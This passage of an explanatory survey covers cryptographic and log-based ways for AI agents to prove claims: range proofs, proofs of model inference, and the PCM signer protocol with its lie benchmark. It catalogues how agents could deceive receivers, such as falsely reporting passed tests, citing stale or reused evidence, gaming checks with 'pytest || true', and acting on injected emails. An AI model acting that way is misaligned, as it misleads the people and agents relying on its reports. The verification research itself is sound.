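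He ran eleven experiments under eight labels. The first is an honest run for comparison.

| Label | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Send an honest proof | Accepted |
| T1 | Ask the normal prover program for a proof about a $12.5 million order | The program refuses |
| T2 | Flip one bit of a proof; swap two of the digit commitments | Both rejected |
| T3 | Reuse a proof with another nonce | Rejected |
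| T4 | Reuse a proof with another version of the predicate | Rejected |
| T5 | Publish a predicate without a signature; publish one signed with the wrong key | Both rejected |
| T6 | Edit a log entry afterwards | Detected |
| T7 | Commit to 2 where a binary digit belongs; try 2,000 random forgeries | None accepted |

He then tested the system over live connections. Over MCP, the gateway let a compliant order through. It rejected an order with no proof, one with an altered proof, one with a valid proof taken from another order, and one above the cap. A2A requests went through the same checks and into the same log. All nineteen tests of the two protocols passed.

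The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gopalakrishna chose the attacks on his own system. T1 shows only that the unmodified prover program behaves well, and a compromised agent could run a different one. T7 covers that case, but its 2,000 random forgeries would probably also fail against a far weaker scheme, and Gopalakrishna calls T7 a sanity check on the code. The published mathematics of Schnorr's protocol and Bulletproofs is the reason to believe that false proofs fail. The experiments mainly show that he connected the parts correctly.

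Even when the amount is hidden, the gateway and anyone watching the network can see who proves which predicate and how often. They can tell from a burst of cap checks that somebody is trading.

### Proving facts to an auditor afterwards

*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs for auditing, a different purpose. In its system, zk-MCP, two agents communicate over ordinary MCP and see each other's messages in full. After the session, an agent sends a proof to an outside auditor, who is not supposed to see the messages. The proof comes too late to help the receiving agent decide whether to act.

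The proof covers a batch of messages of up to 64 bytes each. It shows that every message has the required format, with a "type" field that matches exactly one of eight known types. The auditor receives the number of messages of each type and a hash of every message. Jing and Qi also want agents to prove how many tokens they used and that their output is authentic, but the proof they specify covers only the format, the counts and the hashes. The agent also picks which messages go into the proof, so the auditor needs another source, such as the other agent, to confirm that these were the messages exchanged.

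Jing and Qi compute the hashes from the message and its length, without a random number. This weakens privacy because an auditor who suspects what a short message contains can hash the guess and compare the hashes. A Pedersen commitment would prevent this.

Their system also needs a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates public parameters before anyone can make proofs. Whoever generates them may also learn a secret, called a trapdoor, that would let them forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes another proof system with a trusted setup, warns that locally generated test parameters offer no security against the party that made them. Bulletproofs need no trusted setup.

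### Proving which model produced an output

A company that pays for answers from a large model can't tell from the text whether the provider used a cheaper model instead. Agents have the same problem when one tells another that a certain model reviewed a contract. A *proof of inference* shows that a model with particular weights (the numbers produced by training) computed the output.

The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and later sends a proof with each answer. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the checker knows the model's architecture, the input, the output and the commitment, but the weights stay private. *zkComposer* (2026) explains that the provider also commits to the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. The provider proves that each of these values follows from the ones before.

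Most of these steps multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1, the inputs are 2 and 5, and the provider claims that the result is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. The checker can test this with the *sumcheck protocol*:

1. Both sides treat the weights as points on a straight line, w(t) = 3 − 2t, which gives 3 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. The inputs lie on x(t) = 2 + 3t.
2. The provider multiplies the two lines and sends the result, g(t) = 6 + 5t − 6t².
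3. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 5 = 11.
4. The checker picks a random t, say 7, and confirms that g(7) = w(7) × x(7). Both sides are −253.

If the provider claimed 12, it would have to send a different formula in step 2 to pass step 3. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of t, so a random t almost certainly exposes the false one. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the checker chooses t from about 2¹²⁴ values. For longer sums, the protocol repeats these steps, halving the number of terms each time, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. At the end, the checker needs the value of the line through the weights at only one random point. The provider supplies this value with a proof that it matches the commitment, so the checker never has to read the weights.

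Other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, use functions that are hard to express with sums and products. For these steps, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

These proofs require exact arithmetic, but models normally use floating-point numbers. Floating-point results are rounded at each step, so a sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. This small difference can change one token, which can then change the tokens after it. Most systems therefore prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which sometimes gives different answers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text.

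### The leading systems of 2025 and 2026

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves inference for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the system doesn't yet handle long replies. *ZKTorch* (2025) introduces a compiler that turns many kinds of models into a form that supports such proofs.

Proofs for much larger models followed in late 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It can prove that a reply came from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but warns that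 the paper, the Lean version and the program people run may not match exactly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the proofs hide the weights but not the architecture, and the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the provider's ordinary floating-point software unchanged. The provider records its computation, and the proof checks only randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing each a limited rounding error. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. At the default threshold of σ = 0.5, with k = 105, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. But the proof does not guarantee catching a provider that stays below the threshold by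 skipping just under half of the computation in every answer. Song sets the threshold this high because the common ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation.

| System | Largest model proved | What the proof covers | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Inference in simplified arithmetic | Yes |
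| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | A random sample of layers | Makes no such claim |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | 400 billion | By default, one token that follows up to 1,024 tokens of text | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | A whole reply, with up to 16,384 tokens of text in total | No |
| FlashProve-Next, by Song | 0.6 billion at full strength | Random samples of ordinary inference | By design, but the proof of this is incomplete for the newest version |

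"The model wrote this reply" can therefore mean quite different things. Solberg says FlashProve would accept a reply that the provider cut short, since the shortened text is still correct output up to the cut. His own proofs cover where the model stops and how it chooses randomly between likely words. The provider can't choose the seed for those random choices, so it can't keep trying seeds until it gets an answer it likes. But each proof reveals a little about the computation, and about 19,000 of them would reveal secret weights completely, so he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

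FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, but it uses a looser rule than requiring each token to be the model's top choice, because the strict rule would reject ordinary replies. None of 192 replies generated with the usual floating-point arithmetic matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position (Ticong, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). A provider who wants exact proofs has to serve the whole-number model to its customers.

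### What a proof of inference shows

A valid proof of inference shows that a particular output came from particular weights on a particular input. If an injected email leads A's model to write that alice approved the refund, A can prove that its model wrote this in response to the email, but the claim is still false. Song states that his system does not cover whether external tools return true information.

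The receiver also needs a reason to trust the committed weights. A commitment is only a short value, and a provider could commit to weights that do almost no real work, the problem *Hollow-LLM Attack* raises. Anyone can check a public model's commitment by recomputing it from the published weights, but for a secret model the receiver has to rely on someone who tested the model behind the same commitment. An outside evaluator could publish its safety results with the commitment, and customers could then check that they are getting the model it tested.

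### Which claims fit a predicate

An agent can express a claim as a predicate if the claim can be stated exactly in terms of data that a program can read. Thresholds, such as the refund limit, work well. So does membership in a list, such as whether a customer lives in a country where a product is sold. The method that proves a digit is 0 or 1 can also prove membership in longer lists. An agent can also combine these conditions with "and" and "or", although Gopalakrishna has so far measured only range proofs.

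Message format is another property well suited to this kind of proof. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes that the issuer of a task put a commitment to the task's rules, such as the permitted structure of messages, into a signed credential. An agent that passes the task on then proves that its message follows the rules without revealing the contents. The paper adds that a hallucinated or malicious message will also pass if it has the right structure.

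Gopalakrishna gives whether a message suits a client as an example of a judgement that can't be reduced to arithmetic. One could replace it with narrower conditions, such as recommending only funds below a certain risk rating, but a message can meet all of them and still be wrong for a client who needs the money next month.

An agent could also have a language model judge the message and prove that the model did so. Gopalakrishna describes a system called NiyamAI in which an agent may call a tool only with a zero-knowledge proof that a separate judge model ran correctly. If the judge approves a risky fund for a cautious pensioner, the proof will still pass, because it shows only that the judge gave this answer.

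## How can an agent prove that something happened?

An agent can prove that something happened only if another party witnessed and recorded it. A logical proof has to assume that alice approved order 81, and a cryptographic proof can't establish that she did because nothing in A's own data shows whether she clicked "approve" that morning.

B can avoid the problem for events it can repeat. If B has the code, it can run the refund tests itself instead of relying on A's test run. But B can't repeat alice's decision, and a new connection to api.example.com wouldn't show whether A had connected before.

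People have long relied on witnesses to prove that something happened. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the practice back to Mesopotamian contracts of around 3000 BCE, which carried the seals of named witnesses. For agents, the witness can be a program that the sender does not control. Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), published in October 2026, builds on this idea.

### The signer and its log

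In PCM, A's tool calls go through a service called the signer. It holds every key and writes the log, and it runs where A can't change it. The refund request takes shape as follows:

1. A asks to make a tool call, such as running the refund tests. The signer applies the operator's policy, which may allow the call, flag it, refuse it or require a person's answer. It records the decision.
2. If the policy requires an answer from alice, the signer asks her and records both the question and her reply.
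3. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. For other calls, A runs the tool and reports the result itself. A network monitor can also report A's connections.
4. The signer gives each record a number and a time and appends it to the log.
5. A writes its message to B, attaches the records that support each claim, and asks the signer to sign all of it. The signer adds the time and a nonce. It refuses if A has named another agent as the sender.

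The signer doesn't check the claims before signing, because that is B's job.

The log holds a commitment to the arguments of each tool call instead of the arguments themselves. A can open the commitments for the calls that B needs to see and leave the others closed. B still learns a lot from the records it receives, including tool names, call times and who approved the calls.

### Finding one record in a log of eight

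B needs to know that a record is in the log, but A shouldn't have to send the whole log. PCM uses a method from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the exact rules.

Suppose the log has eight records, d₀ to d₇, and d₅ is alice's approval. Let H be a hash function. The signer hashes each record as hᵢ = H(0, dᵢ), then hashes the results in pairs, using H(1, left, right), until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

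| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h₀₋₇ |
| Halves | h₀₋₃, h₄₋₇ |
| Pairs | h₀₋₁, h₂₋₃, h₄₋₅, h₆₋₇ |
| Records | h₀, h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, h₇ |

The signer signs a *checkpoint*, which consists mainly of the root and the number of records. To show that d₅ is in the log, A sends the record, its number and three hashes: h₄, h₆₋₇ and h₀₋₃. These three hashes are the *inclusion proof*. B computes:

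1. h₅ = H(0, d₅)
2. h₄₋₅ = H(1, h₄, h₅)
3. h₄₋₇ = H(1, h₄₋₅, h₆₋₇)
4. h₀₋₇ = H(1, h₀₋₃, h₄₋₇)

If the last value equals the root in the signed checkpoint, d₅ is in the log. B can work out the order of each pair from the record's number, 5, which is 101 in binary. B reads the digits from right to left, putting the supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0.

If A raises the limit in alice's approval from 20000 to 50000 cents, h₅ changes, and so does every hash above it. To get the same root, A would need two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find. The 0 or 1 at the start of each input prevents A from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. The proof grows slowly as the log grows, and for a record among a million it needs only 20 hashes.

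A similar calculation shows that nobody has rewritten old records. Suppose B kept the checkpoint with root h₀₋₃ from when the log had four records. When the log has eight, its operator sends h₄₋₇, and B checks that H(1, h₀₋₃, h₄₋₇) equals the new root. If the operator had changed d₂ in the meantime, the two would not match. Laurie and colleagues call this a *consistency proof*.

An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to B and the other to an auditor. Each version would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat the log as a trusted third party. In PCM's optional defence, outside witnesses add their signatures to a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every earlier checkpoint they have seen.

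### Why A's own report never counts as proof

B checks the message offline, without contacting A, the signer or alice. It needs the signer's public key and the agreed message format in advance. B first confirms that the signer signed this exact message, and that the message is addressed to B, is recent and hasn't arrived before. For each claim, it then checks the inclusion proofs and confirms that the records come from A's own session. Without that last check, A could attach an approval that alice gave to another agent.

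A genuine record can still contain a false statement. If A runs the tests itself and falsely reports that they passed, the signer still records A's report, and the inclusion proof is still correct. PCM therefore marks each tool result according to who reported it. The signer sets this mark from the identity of the program that connected to it, so A can't change the mark by writing "executor" in its report. A claim that rests only on A's report never counts as proven.

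The checker gives each claim one of three results:

- *Proven* means that a record written by someone other than A supports exactly what the claim states.
- *Unproven* means that A attached no evidence or only its own report, that the record shows less than the claim, or that the checker can't tell whether the two match.
- *Failed* means that the claim is malformed, that the evidence doesn't verify, or that no attached record supports the claim.

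B rejects a message if any claim in it fails. If no claim fails but one is unproven, B flags the message and treats that claim as supported only by A's word. This distinguishes an honest agent that lacks evidence from one that attaches a forgery. Some claims fail even when A attaches no evidence. For example, the command "pytest || true" reports success whether or not the tests pass, so the checker never accepts it as a test run.

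PCM has four types of claim.

| Claim | What proves it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed | An executor ran exactly the stated command, and it succeeded | A ran the tests and reported the result |
| A person approved a call | The person's answer, the signer's question and the call itself, all linked | The answer alone |
| A reached a host | A monitor recorded a connection, or an executor successfully fetched a page from the host | An attempt to connect |
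| A wrote a file | An executor wrote the complete file at the stated path, and its hash matches | An edit to part of a file |

The approval claim needs three records because A chooses the names of its own calls. A could ask to read a harmless file, name the call "refund-81-approved" and get alice to approve it. An early draft of PCM would have accepted her answer as proof that she had approved the refund. The checker now follows the links from her answer to the question and from the question to the call.

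A could also cite a real approval of a $5 refund while asking for $50. Ghosh originally left B to compare the two amounts, and six such lies went undetected in his first tests. In the current version, A can ask the checker to compare them, and a message format can require this check.

### Permissions that start with a person

A message may also carry a *grant*, which sets out what an agent may ask for. In the refund example, alice approves terms that let A request refunds of up to 20000 cents on order 81 for the next hour. The signer then issues a signed grant with exactly those terms. Only a person can start this chain, and agents can't approve grants for themselves. If the operator's policy never calls for a person's approval, the signer can't issue any grants.

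If the terms allow it, A can pass some or all of its permission to another agent. Suppose alice's grant allows this and expires at 18:00. The signer would treat A's proposals for agent C as follows.

| Proposed grant for C | Signer's decision |
|---|---|
| Order = 81, amount ≤ 5000, until 17:30 | Issues it |
| Order = 81, amount ≤ 30000, until 17:00 | Refuses, because the amount is higher, although the time is shorter |
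| Amount ≤ 5000, until 17:30 | Refuses, because the order number is missing |
| Order ≤ 81, order ≥ 81, amount ≤ 5000, until 17:30 | Refuses, although the terms allow only order 81 |

The signer refuses the last proposal because the signing rules compare conditions one at a time, using a fixed table. These rules are stricter than necessary, but different programs can easily apply the table in the same way.

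Let S(g) be the set of requests that grant g allows. Each new grant gᵢ must satisfy S(gᵢ) ⊆ S(gᵢ₋₁), so no grant in the chain allows a request outside S(g₀), the set that alice approved. When the message arrives, B rechecks the whole chain and checks that the request satisfies every grant in it.

PCM has no way to revoke a grant, so if alice changes her mind, the grant remains valid until it expires. This is why the signer limits the first grant in a chain to 24 hours. An injected instruction can also make A request any refund within the grant's limits.

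### The PCM-Lies benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of them lies. He generated the messages from real activity in which test suites ran, programs wrote files and fetched pages from a local web server, and accounts with names such as alice answered approval requests. He labelled each message by what had happened, not by a checker's verdict.

| Kind of lie | Classes | Lies | Accepted by PCM | Example |
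|---|---|---|---|---|
| False account of events | 4 | 191 | 0 | A claims that failed tests passed |
| Forged or reused evidence | 7 | 361 | 10 | A attaches records from another agent's session |
| False permission | 4 | 64 | 0 | A uses an expired grant |
| Misleading spelling | 1 | 96 | 0 | A writes an address that different programs read differently |

PCM rejected 626 of the lies, flagged 76 and accepted 10 (1.4%). Of the flagged lies, 36 rested on A's own report, and the checker couldn't decide the other 40. The low error rate therefore depends on B not acting on flagged messages as though they were proven. If it did, it would act on 86 lies instead of 10.

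Ghosh wrote down four hypotheses before the first run, and two of them failed. One was that PCM would accept no lies. The other was that at least 99% of honest claims with suitable evidence would be proven, but only 76 of 78 (97.4%) were. In both exceptions, A had fetched a page and the server had returned "404 Not Found". A had reached the host, as it claimed, but the executor recorded the fetch as a failure, so the checker rejected an honest message.

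The other two hypotheses held. All 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report were classified as unproven, and two separately written checkers agreed on all 926 messages. Ghosh also removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, and the checkers flagged all 60 rather than rejecting them.

The checkers accepted 69 of the 83 messages in the main honest group, flagged 12 and rejected the two with the 404 answers. In the 12 flagged messages, the agent cited a real approval but didn't ask the checker to compare it with the request. PCM did much worse on a separate group of 35 true messages with unusual spellings, accepting 5, flagging 12 and rejecting 18. An honest agent could be rejected for writing 12000.0 instead of 12000. Ghosh had moved four honest fetches with unusual addresses into this group, so they didn't count against his second prediction.

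Ghosh built both the protocol and the benchmark, and no independent public record shows when he wrote the note with his hypotheses. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. He then corrected the protocol and ran it again on almost entirely the same messages, plus 47 new ones to test the corrections. The final figure therefore partly measures how well he fixed faults he had already found. An outside group testing the protocol with its own lies could well find other faults.

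### What signatures and logs miss without rules about claims

Ghosh also compared PCM with six deployed protocols. He modeled what each one lets a receiver check, based on its specification, and didn't run the software. He added these models after seeing PCM's results.

| What the receiver uses | What it can check | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing about the content | 712 |
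| A2A with signed Agent Cards | Who issued the agent's card | 712 |
| uAgents, from Fetch.ai | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 |
| RFC 9421, with checks for repeated messages | The sender's signature on a web request, and its time and nonce | 682 |
| SCITT | Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent, from Mastercard | Signed payment mandates | 509 |
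| AP2 | Signed payment mandates | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | All of the above for these three | 365 |
| PCM | Records and rules for each claim | 10 |

RFC 9421 is a standard for signing web requests. It does not detect a false statement that an agent signs itself, but it caught 30 of the 50 lies that reused an old message. Ten of the 20 it missed arrived after B, the receiving agent, restarted, because the model keeps its list of used nonces in memory and loses it in a restart. PCM prevents this by refusing any message signed before B's current list began.

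SCITT, an internet standard for logging signed statements about software and other products, caught 162 lies, nearly all of which involved forged or altered evidence. But SCITT has no rule requiring a record to match the claim it is attached to. Agent A can attach a genuine record of a visit to one host and claim that it visited another, and the record will pass because it is in the log. PCM uses the same kind of log and adds the missing rules. An operator could add similar rules to SCITT, so the 550 applies only to SCITT without them.

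A payment mandate records what a customer authorised an agent to buy, so AP2 and Verifiable Intent caught most of the lies about permission but none about tests, hosts or files. Three protocols combined still accepted 51.3% of the lies and rejected 16 of the 83 honest messages. These results illustrate that each protocol covers only what its designers meant it to cover. They are less useful for ranking the protocols, because most of the lies concern the four types of claim that PCM was designed to check.

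### Ten lies with genuine evidence

In all ten lies that PCM accepted, A cited real evidence that was out of date. In five of them, A cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, A wrote a file twice and cited the first version.

The checker worked as designed, because in PCM "the tests passed" means only that a test run succeeded at some point. An inclusion proof shows that a record exists, but it can't show that no later record contradicts it. A chooses which records B sees, so A can withhold one that does.

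Ghosh recommends three precautions that B can already take:

- B can set an age limit for the evidence, such as two minutes. It should apply the limit to the oldest record, since A could add a recent one to make the evidence look fresh.
- If B knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any test record from before that time.
- If B has the file, it can compute the hash itself and compare it with the one in the claim.

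Only the check on the file fully rules out a later change. An age limit helps, but the code could change a few seconds after the tests finish.

He has also designed two repairs for a later version of PCM. In one, A would have to send every record of its session from the cited event onwards. Each record already contains the hash of the previous record in that session. The signer would add the hash of the latest record to the message, so B would notice if A had left out a record. B would then see any later test failure in the same session. B still wouldn't see failures in other sessions or changes made by other programs. It also wouldn't see failures before the cited event, so A could repeat an unreliable test until it passed and cite only that run.

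The other repair ties the test to a particular version of the code. The executor would copy that version into a new folder that A can't change, run the tests there and record the version's identifier. B would then compare that identifier with the identifier of the version it is about to use. Hashing A's working folder would be less reliable, because version-control software can ignore a settings file that changes the test results.

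Even a current test result may be worthless if the suite tests nothing, which is a separate problem.

### Other choices of witness

PCM depends on an operator who runs the signer and the executors. Other designs have a different party sign, which changes who can check the records and who could forge them.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, in which the signer is the agent's own runtime, the ordinary program that runs tools for the language model. After each call, the runtime creates a signed receipt with the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, and details such as the number of results. The model never sees the signing key. If the model tells the user that it found five emails but the receipt lists three, a checker detects the difference. The model also labels each claim by its source, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy.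 For example, "Alice sent three emails" comes directly from a tool, while "Alice seems worried" is an inference.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 artificial examples, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It found 91% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 4% of the correct examples. He says NabaOS detects invented tool calls deterministically, but it detected 94.2% of them in the test. Looking up a receipt may be deterministic, but a program first has to recognise the claim in the model's prose, which could explain the misses. He also writes that changing the number of results would invalidate a receipt's signature, but his formula for the signature doesn't include that number. To detect such a change, a checker would have to recount the results from the original output, whose hash the signature does cover.

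NabaOS signs its receipts with a secret key that the checker also needs. This works when a user's software checks that user's own agent. It wouldn't work between A and B, because the key B needs to check A's receipts would also let B forge them. PCM avoids this problem by using public-key signatures. NabaOS's runtime also belongs to whoever operates the agent, so its receipts don't protect against a dishonest operator.

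In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that the agent contacts produces the proof. When A sends a request to api.example.com, the service writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only A's owner can read it, signs the encrypted receipt with its own key, and publishes it in a public log. The issuer of A's access token signs the token, which contains the owner's encryption key, so A can't substitute a key of its own. The owner later searches the log for receipts that belong to that token. Neither A nor its operator can forge a receipt without a service's key.

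Sello is meant for owners who want to review their agents' work, so it doesn't directly help B decide whether to pay. Its records can also be incomplete, because an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and a log operator could return some receipts and withhold others without failing any check. A service could also conspire with the agent's operator to sign false receipts. The largest obstacle is that services have to agree to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that regulation could change this, as could payment systems that pay only services that issue receipts. PCM doesn't need the service's cooperation, because the operator's executor calls the service.

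Most of the designs that Figuera surveys place the signing key with the agent or its operator. In Agent Receipts, the agent's platform holds the key. In Pipelock, a separate program next to the agent holds it, and in AgentROA, a gateway on the operator's network does. In Signet, the MCP server also signs a receipt, although Figuera's comparison table doesn't list Signet as having the service sign. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent signs a record of its request, and an enforcement service then signs that record together with the agent's signature and the decision on the request. The agent's signature ties the agent to the request, but B's only reason to believe the rest of the record is the service's signature.

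### If someone compromises the signer

PCM removes the need to trust the language model, its prompts and its planning code, but not the signer. Ghosh's security proofs assume that the signer is honest. The signer currently uses the same key for messages, grants and log checkpoints, so anyone who steals it can forge a message from any agent, a grant in alice's name with any expiry date, or a checkpoint for a log of invented test runs.

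Outside witnesses partly protect the log. If B requires their signatures, a thief has to show them a log consistent with what they have already seen, and the real signer's next checkpoint will then expose the conflict. Witnesses don't sign messages or grants, so a thief can still forge those easily.

When B learns of the theft, it removes the stolen key from its list. Every message signed with that key then fails verification, including legitimate ones, and senders need new signatures. B also has to treat everything it has accepted since the theft as unverified, though by then it may have paid out the refunds. Ghosh lists a separate key for messages and grants, and a schedule for replacing keys, as work for the next version.

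In Sello, each service has its own key, so a stolen key affects only that service's receipts. The thief could backdate a forged receipt to before the theft, so Figuera instead uses the time the log added the receipt, which the thief can't backdate. Owners reject receipts logged after the service's key was revoked and keep those logged earlier. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

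A faulty signer can do similar damage without any theft. Ghosh simulated one by signing 11 grants that a correct signer would have refused, and B's checker rejected all of them because they broke rules that B checks itself. B can't detect a signer that records an approval alice never gave, because that record looks exactly like a real one.

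## What does it cost to make and check proofs while agents are running?

A receiver can check evidence for a short factual claim, such as a refund limit or alice's approval, in about a millisecond. Proving that a large language model produced a particular reply takes the sender a minute or more, and with one current system the receiver then needs 19 seconds to check the proof.

Evidence takes work to make and check. Somebody also has to write the predicate beforehand, the sender may have to wait for a person or another program, and the evidence makes the message larger.

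The table lists published measurements. Gopalakrishna measured the range proofs, Ghosh measured the signed records in PCM, and Song measured FlashProve-Next. The other three rows on language models come from Solberg, who compared his system, Sable, with FlashProve and with zkLLM, a system from 2024. The packet filters are Necula and Lee's. The hardware differs so much between rows that only large differences in the results are meaningful.

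| Evidence | Time to make | Size | Time to check | Hardware and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical proof that a packet filter is safe | 5–10 s | 385–1,024 bytes with the filter | 0.8–2.4 ms | DEC Alpha, 1996 |
| Range proof for one 32-bit number | 6.2 ms | 608 bytes | 1.0 ms | One virtual Intel Xeon core, August 2026 |
| One range proof for sixteen 64-bit numbers | About 173 ms | 928 bytes | 13.7 ms | One virtual Intel Xeon core, August 2026 |
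| PCM message with signed records | About 1 s, mostly waiting | 1.9–11.7 KB | 0.8–1.2 ms | Apple silicon, October 2026 |
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | – | – | Nvidia A100, 2024 |
| Sable, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 to make, one Xeon core to check, November 2026 |
| FlashProve, 400 billion parameters, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s for all 24 | About 18.8 MB per request | – | Nvidia H100, November 2026 |
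| FlashProve-Next, 0.6 billion parameters, random samples | 450 s | 8 MiB | About 10 ms | Nvidia RTX 6000D to make, Apple M1 to check, November 2026 |
| Attestation with a range proof | No hardware timing yet | Several KB | No hardware timing yet | Software stand-in for the hardware, August 2026 |

### Writing the predicate beforehand

Even a short predicate must be specified in full detail before a program can check it. PCM has four types of claim, yet its specification includes a table of 54 tool names, a list of 42 ways to start a test run, and 187 test cases that every checker must pass. Ghosh needed this detail because ordinary software libraries disagree about how to read a web address or a shell command, and a sender could exploit any disagreement between two checkers.

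After release, the governance team still has to sign and publish a new version of the predicate whenever the refund limit changes.

Preparing a model for proofs of inference includes converting it to whole-number arithmetic, which makes its answers slightly worse. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scores 88.0% against 88.6%. This loss of quality affects every reply customers receive, even if nobody ever checks a proof.

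### Range proofs and signed records

The range-proof figures are for one number, but a refund limit needs two such proofs. With 32-bit numbers, the two proofs take about 12 ms to make and 2 ms to check. Gopalakrishna allows 10 to 50 ms for a tool call in a fast loop and 100 ms to 1 s for handing a task to another agent, so the proofs fit within both limits. Fetching the amount and getting a nonce from the gateway take extra time.

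The time a proof takes depends far more on the method than on the size of the number. A Bulletproof for a 64-bit number takes 11.5 ms to make. With the older method, which commits to each binary digit separately, a proof for a 32-bit number takes 749 ms to make and 766 ms to check, and it is 28.3 KB long.

PCM's evidence makes a message 4.5 to 16 times as large as the same request without it. A request with only a grant is 1.9 KB at the median, one with a single claim about a test run is 4.2 KB, and one with alice's approval is 6.1 KB because the approval needs three linked records. The checker reads the evidence and passes only the results to B's model, which would otherwise have to read roughly 3,000 tokens for the largest request, which has three claims.

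A may have to wait about a second before it can send the message. PCM's signer writes at most one log checkpoint per second on request, and A can't attach an inclusion proof until a checkpoint covers the record. If alice approved the refund ten minutes ago, a checkpoint already covers her answer and A can send the message at once. If A still has to ask her, the extra second hardly matters, since she may take much longer than that to answer.

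### Proofs of model inference

In 2024, zkLLM took more than 13 minutes, or 392 ms per token, to prove a computation over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable takes 22.6 ms per token for a model more than twice as large. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, and unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't hide the model's weights.

FlashProve takes about 9 ms per token when it handles 24 texts together, and it hides the weights. But by default it checks only the one token that follows each text, so each checked token takes more than 9 seconds of GPU time.

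Sable's per-token figure needs the same care, because it counts prompt tokens as well as generated ones. Solberg's test used 4,080 prompt tokens and 16 generated tokens, and the proof covers all of them. A one-sentence answer about a long contract therefore takes as much work to prove as a long answer to a short question, if the total length is the same.

A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Making it takes 50 times as long as running the whole-number model and about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit version with fast serving software. The first proof on a new machine takes about 25 minutes because the software has to compile its GPU programs.

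The proof is also large, at 134.8 MiB (141 MB). Sending it takes 1.1 seconds at 1 Gbit/s and 23 seconds at 50 Mbit/s. Storing the proofs of a million replies for later audits would take 141 terabytes.

Other designs produce smaller proofs but support only smaller models so far. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, and the proof for each part of a layer is about 3.6 KB. Making each proof takes about 6.3 seconds, even for very small models, and the times given for a model the size of GPT-2 are projections. FlashProve-Next, which checks random samples, produces a proof that takes 10 ms to check but seven and a half minutes to make for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

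An agent can therefore attach a proof of inference to a report that someone will read tomorrow, but attaching one to each step of a live conversation would make the other agents wait.

### Attested hardware

An attestation identifies the program that ran but doesn't prove each step of the computation, so the computation needed to make and check one should depend little on how long the program ran. Gopalakrishna has tested his combination of attestation and range proof only with a software stand-in for the hardware. He expects real hardware to add time to check a chain of certificates and to produce an attestation document of several kilobytes, much larger than the range proof.

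Each time the operator rebuilds the attested program, the value that identifies it changes, and the governance team has to register the new value. Song points out that this kind of attestation also requires particular GPUs and isn't available on other AI chips such as Google's TPUs.

### When a model has to find a logical proof

A computer can usually check a logical proof quickly, but nobody can predict how long it will take to find one. ShannonProver's searches took hours, which is far too slow for a refund.

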